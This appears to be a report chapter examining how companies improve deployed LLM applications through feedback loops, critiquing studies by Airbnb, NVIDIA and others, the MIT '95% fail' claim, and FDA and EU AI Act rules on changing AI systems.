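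All 20 agents reached users, but they had little freedom, so this doesn't show that reference datasets are unnecessary. Sixteen follow a sequence of tasks that developers fixed in advance. An agent for insurance claims, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. A team whose experts approve every action can manage without a good test set for longer than a team whose agent pays refunds by itself.

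Model upgrades cause problems even for these cautious designs. The team behind one software development agent runs old models alongside new ones because its prompts and evals had come to depend on how the old models behaved. Interviewees said they avoided fine-tuning because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Automatic prompt optimisers such as GEPA were also rare, with only 9% of 53 survey respondents using one.

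The sample is strongly skewed. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and events about agents, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies couldn't take part because of their policies. Interviewees described their own systems, and nobody audited their answers. Most importantly, the main results exclude projects that never reached users. If failed projects also used short workflows and human checks, these practices don't explain success. Interviewees also named older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and teams with today's models may well allow more than 10 steps. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

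### Airbnb: corrections as part of the job

Airbnb has an assistant that drafts replies for its customer support staff. To improve it, the company used to have annotators label old conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and one round of updates took three months. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 40 support staff in the United States did the labelling while they answered customers. They had time to do this because they worked on a messaging channel where customers expect a reply within hours.

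For each case, the employee saw two suggested replies in random order and made four annotations:

1. which reply was better, and by how much;
2. whether they would use it, and why;
3. whether the documents that the assistant had retrieved were relevant;
4. which documents or facts they needed that the assistant had not found.

The fourth annotation is the hardest to get any other way. If the search missed a policy, the log of retrieved documents won't include it, but the employee who had to find it knows which policy was missing.

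The staff annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day. At that rate, 40 people need fewer than 12 working days, so the claim that updates now take weeks instead of months is plausible. Before training, a language model filtered out annotations that looked unreliable or contradicted what the employee had sent.

The best-known result concerns recall, here the share of relevant documents that the search includes when it picks 75 out of about 10,000.

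| Training data for the search | Recall |
|---|---|
| None from this comparison (the existing system) | 0.634 |
| Offline annotations | 0.670 |
| Live annotations, unfiltered | 0.670 |
| Live annotations, filtered | 0.708 |

Zhao and colleagues report an improvement of 11.7% from the first row to the last. Training on offline annotations also produced nearly half of that gain (0.036 of 0.074), so the live method's advantage over the old one is only 0.038.

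Even that advantage may not come from live labelling. Without the filter, live annotations did no better than offline ones. The filter removed 14% of the examples used to train the search and ranking models, and the paper has no test of offline annotations with the same filter, so filtering might have helped those just as much. The test cases also came from the most recent tenth of the live annotations, which probably favoured a model trained on earlier live annotations. Speed is a safer argument for the live method. If a support policy changes in March, annotations that reach the model in April are more useful than equally good ones that arrive in June.

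Zhao and colleagues also found that live annotations were more reliable than offline ones, but their measure of reliability is narrow. Reviewers checked whether an employee's annotations fitted the reply that the employee sent. Agreement on document relevance was 0.44 offline and 0.92 live. People who label their own work tend to give labels that fit it, even when both are wrong. For example, an employee who misunderstands a policy can mislabel a document and give the customer the same wrong information.

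The median time for each of the four annotation steps was between one and two minutes, but some cases took far longer. The averages add up to almost 16 minutes per case, or nearly three hours a day for eleven cases. Some of that time must be lunch breaks and interruptions. With the extreme values trimmed, the total is about 10 minutes per case, or just under two hours a day. Zhao and colleagues write that the annotators stayed about as productive as their coworkers, but give no figures, and they list fatigue as a risk if the work continues for longer.

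A second experiment, on about 2,000 cases, suggests how to reduce the burden on busier channels. Staff who annotated after the conversation did just as well on the first three steps. On the fourth, agreement fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, perhaps because staff forget what they had to look up. Airbnb therefore recommends asking them about missing knowledge straight away if customers can wait, and leaving the other steps until later.

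### NVIDIA: a small share of the complaints

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop at NVIDIA, organised by the four MAPE stages, for NVInfo, an assistant that answers employees' questions about subjects such as holidays, company policies and the café menu. More than 30,000 people can use NVInfo, and about 800 do in a given week, asking around 2,000 questions in total. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, and another step rewrites the question as search terms.

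In three months, employees gave 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were negative. At 2,000 questions a week, roughly one answer in twenty got a rating. The team traced 26 of the complaints to the router, which, for example, sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays. After reading 250 of the complaints, the team estimated that about 16 more came from bad rewriting.

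Shukla and colleagues call these the two major failure modes, but together they account for only 8.45% of the complaints. Their table lists the other 91.5% as "Other Errors". Fixing both faults completely would not have helped about 453 of the 495 unhappy employees. The team probably chose these faults because each belongs to one component and has a checkable answer. That is a reasonable way to get a first loop working, but if the team had used the shop's error analysis, which weighted frequency by harm, they would have investigated the 91.5% first.

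The team replaced the original router, Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, with the 8-billion-parameter version. The smaller model got only 14% of questions right as supplied, but 86% with a better prompt and 96% after fine-tuning, which matched the old router. It was almost nine times smaller (the paper rounds this to ten) and cut routing time from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. An employee would struggle to notice the difference, because a full answer took about 12 seconds. At 2,000 questions a week, the change saves six minutes of waiting per week across the whole company. The smaller model also needs much less hardware, which may have mattered more than the time saved.

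The old router's 96% may be an artefact of how the team built its dataset, which had 729 original questions and 32 corrected ones. NVInfo also received exactly 729 positive ratings, so the original questions were probably those that employees had liked, and the team probably treated the old router's choices as the right answers. The old router would then be right on all 729 and wrong on all 32, for a score of 95.8%. If so, the test mostly measured how well the small model had learned to imitate the large one. It can't show whether the new router makes fewer mistakes, and two routers with the same score may fail on different questions.

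The team used an LLM judge to find routing errors. It flagged 140 of the 495 complaints, and experts confirmed 32 of those flags, or 23%. Shukla and colleagues nevertheless write that the judge detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%". That figure looks like the share of flags that were false alarms, which was 108 out of 140, or 77%. It could also be a rough measure of accuracy over all 495 complaints. If the judge missed no errors, it was right about 387 complaints, or 78%. On the same assumption, a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 463, or 94%.

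The judge was still of some use as a first filter, because reading 140 flagged complaints to find 32 errors is much quicker than reading all 495. But estimating how many errors it missed would require reading a sample of the 355 complaints it didn't flag.

To improve the rewriting step, the team picked out 10 bad rewrites from the 250 complaints it had read and chose four as templates. A larger language model used those four and company documents to generate 5,000 synthetic examples. The team trained the new model on 80% of them, used 10% to tune the training and kept 10% for the test. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, or about 18 more correct answers on 500 test examples. That gain could be luck unless the old and new models mostly failed on the same questions. Part of it may also come from the new model learning patterns specific to the generator, which produced both the 4,000 training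 examples and the test.

The paper gives two examples of questions that NVInfo now answers correctly, but it reports no ratings from after the release. The case shows that a company can use complaints to retrain a model, but it is poor evidence that employees got better answers. NVIDIA also sells the software that the team used and the paper recommends.

### Conversations that the team may not read

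NVIDIA's policies restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, and the team had to remove personal information to comply with European and Californian privacy law. Shukla and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis. But they also describe a database that records every question and response, so the restriction may have covered how long the team could keep the records or who could use them.

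Such restrictions are likely to be common. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of respondents said their agents retrieve confidential data. The insurance team handles medical records and relies on contracts that forbid its model supplier to train on that data. Some other companies couldn't send sensitive data to a supplier at all, so they ran an openly available model themselves.

A partial record is enough to identify some faults. When NVInfo sent a question about vacation days to the holidays part, the mistake was clear without the answer. To catch such faults, the team could keep only the question, the route and the rewritten search terms. But to catch a misquoted policy, someone has to compare the answer with the document. A company could let a reviewer inside the human resources department read the full conversations and pass on only the type of fault.

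### Experts and the rules in their heads

NVIDIA's engineers found that reading 250 complaints by hand took too long to repeat on a larger scale. Two teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues needed months to collect and label data, one for insurance claims and one for diagnosing failures in computer systems. Neither field had a public dataset to start from. Checking can also be slow, because a mistake in an insurance request may only surface weeks later, as a lost payment or a delay to a patient's treatment.

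Two of the interviewed teams reduce the work by having a judge score its confidence in each response. Experts read the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the experts would miss responses that the judge scored wrongly but with high confidence.

Reganti and Badam have found that specialists often resist taking part when they think the product threatens their jobs, according to ZenML's summary of their interview. This fear can be rational. Airbnb's support staff were training a system that writes support replies, and Zhao and colleagues list "fuller automation" among their next directions, though for the labelling rather than the support work. A company that wants careful corrections should be able to tell its staff how it will use those corrections.

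Experts often contribute knowledge that nobody has written down in a form the application can use. Without that knowledge, the application can make reasonable but wrong guesses. When an employee asked NVInfo about the "RESS planning team", the assistant searched for a "Resource Planning team" and found nothing. RESS is NVIDIA's abbreviation for Real Estate and Site Services. When an employee in the Netherlands asked when pay day was, the assistant searched for American pay dates.

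NVIDIA's remedy was fine-tuning. A glossary might have fixed the abbreviation error in an afternoon, and anyone could have updated the entry when the department changed its name. But a glossary wouldn't have helped with the Dutch pay day query, where the assistant needed a general rule to keep the employee's location in the search.

### Owners, suppliers and security officers

Reganti told O'Reilly that in machine-learning work, engineers used to build a model, a separate team would test it, and specialists would look at the results later. She argues that this no longer works because they all need to discuss the same failures. Fixing a wrong answer about Canadian vacation might mean changing the router, the search or the policy document, and they first have to agree on which.

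A careful design can fail when ownership of the system is divided. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but the agent could still get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Prompts can't reliably fix this, and the application's developers may not have the authority to change the permissions on either. Another team sells an agent that it adapts to each client's tools and local dialogue. The team can't build one test set for all its clients, so it relies on A/B tests and client feedback.

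Reganti and Badam see leadership as the answer to such deadlocks. They praise the chief executive of Rackspace, a cloud computing company, who sets aside 4 to 6 a.m. every day to catch up on AI. An executive who knows the technology can decide who should make a repair, but one example is little evidence that this habit leads to better AI products.

Reganti's clients mostly don't mind being locked in to one supplier. They already have a contract with a large one and expect any rival's lead to disappear within weeks. This reasoning is fair for a summary that a person reads, but riskier for an application with strict output formats, as the makers of the database-query product discovered when their model was retired. Seventeen of the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied used proprietary models, so few of those teams could keep an old model indefinitely.

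A security review can end a project. Reganti described building a complete product for a client whose chief information security officer then ruled that the company couldn't deploy it. She says many companies leave out their compliance staff at the beginning and then scrap entire projects. Her firm now gives clients an outline of the planned architecture and asks for legal and security approval before it builds anything.

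One approval at the start may not be enough for a product that keeps changing. If the shop's security reviewer approves an assistant that drafts replies, and the team later adds a refund tool, the reviewer has never considered the riskiest part. It would help to agree in advance which changes need another review, such as a new tool or a new source of customer data, and which don't, such as a reworded greeting.

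In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance as their biggest challenge, 17% chose compliance and user trust, and 3% chose transparency and governance. These figures come from 29 answers by teams whose agents had reached a trial or full use, so they would leave out teams whose security officer had stopped the project.

### The cost of the loop

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed consider the price of running a model negligible next to the salaries of the doctors and engineers whose time it saves. One exception, a team that migrates large amounts of code, fine-tuned an open model and ran it on hardware the company already owned.

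People's time is the larger expense, and much of it doesn't depend on how busy the application is. Suppose reading traces, updating test cases and checking the judge take 40 hours a month at £30 an hour, or £1,200. This adds 12p to each of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations. A company's internal assistant with 500 conversations a month would need almost as much attention, which would cost about £2.40 per conversation. A large company may have dozens of such small applications. It can reasonably run the full loop only for its busy or dangerous applications, and can pool the evidence from the others, as Kellogg and colleagues propose for hospitals.

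Many companies also can't say what they get for the money. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, only 39% had compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed.

### The claim that 95% of pilots bring no return

The best-known statistic about AI in companies comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease et al., July 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT. It found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many people have since repeated this as "95% of pilots fail".

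On the report's own figures, 75% of pilots fell short, not 95%. About 60% of the organisations had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use, so a quarter of those that reached a pilot succeeded. The 95% also includes organisations that had never run a pilot. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use.

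The evidence was also thin. It came from 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and public accounts of some 300 projects. The researchers judged a tool's success largely by whether executives or users had noticed a marked and lasting effect. A company that never measured how long the work took before the tool arrived would have trouble reporting a return even if there was one. The report presents its findings as preliminary.

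Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't retain feedback or adapt to how a company works, which is the fault that a calibration loop should correct. But Project NANDA develops infrastructure for agents that learn and cooperate, so it stood to benefit from this diagnosis. The interviews with NVIDIA-style teams that got a loop working can't confirm the diagnosis either, because a study of deployed agents leaves out the failures, and neither report gives a trustworthy failure rate.

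### Medical devices: approval for changes in advance

In regulated work, a team that fixes a fault may still have to wait for permission to release the fix. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that uses AI, before they go on sale, and a significant change can require another application. A company that improved its model every month could therefore spend most of the year on applications.

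The FDA lets device makers submit planned changes for review in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

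Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan could include retraining the model twice a year on scans from additional hospitals, testing each version on scans kept out of training, and releasing a version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the last one without more false alarms. The plan wouldn't cover a later change that made the software look for tumours as well.

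*FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the first version of the guidance to December 2024 and the current one to 18 August 2025. The FDA still listed it as final in February 2026. The guidance applies to all three main routes to the US market, from devices that resemble an existing product to those that carry the most risk. It also sets out which changes still need a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

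A plan of this kind prevents a team from lowering its standard after seeing the results, since the FDA has already seen the standard. But it suits only improvements that somebody foresaw. Reganti and Badam's loop exists largely to discover failures that nobody predicted, and fixes for those may have to take the slow route. A maker that rents its model can also hardly describe in advance what its supplier will change.

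### The EU AI Act: monitoring and substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. An ordinary AI shop assistant isn't among them, though customers must be told that they are talking to an AI.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to technical standards and national assessment bodies not being ready in time.

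Once the duties apply, Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release (SpringLex, 2024, an online copy of the law). A provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Some of the data may come from companies that use the system, which may have the same reasons as NVIDIA for not storing or sharing conversations. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it.

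The Act also requires a new assessment when a provider makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented at the start don't count. This exception resembles the FDA's plans. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought takes on the provider's duties for it.

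The transition rules could discourage companies from improving their systems. Cooley explains that a system lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For example, a company might have software from 2026 that ranks job applicants and often misreads foreign qualifications. The software stays exempt if the company leaves the fault alone, but the full rules apply if the company redesigns it in 2028 to fix the fault. A small correction probably wouldn't trigger the full rules, so the company has a reason to prefer one even where a redesign would be better.

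CC/CD increases an application's agency gradually, and under rules like these each increase raises a legal question. The bank's tool for looking up lending policies probably isn't high-risk. But its underwriters came to want a version that would draw on past decisions, and that version could help judge whether a person is creditworthy. The Act lists that use as high-risk if the applicants are individuals, so the bank would need legal advice before its team built it.
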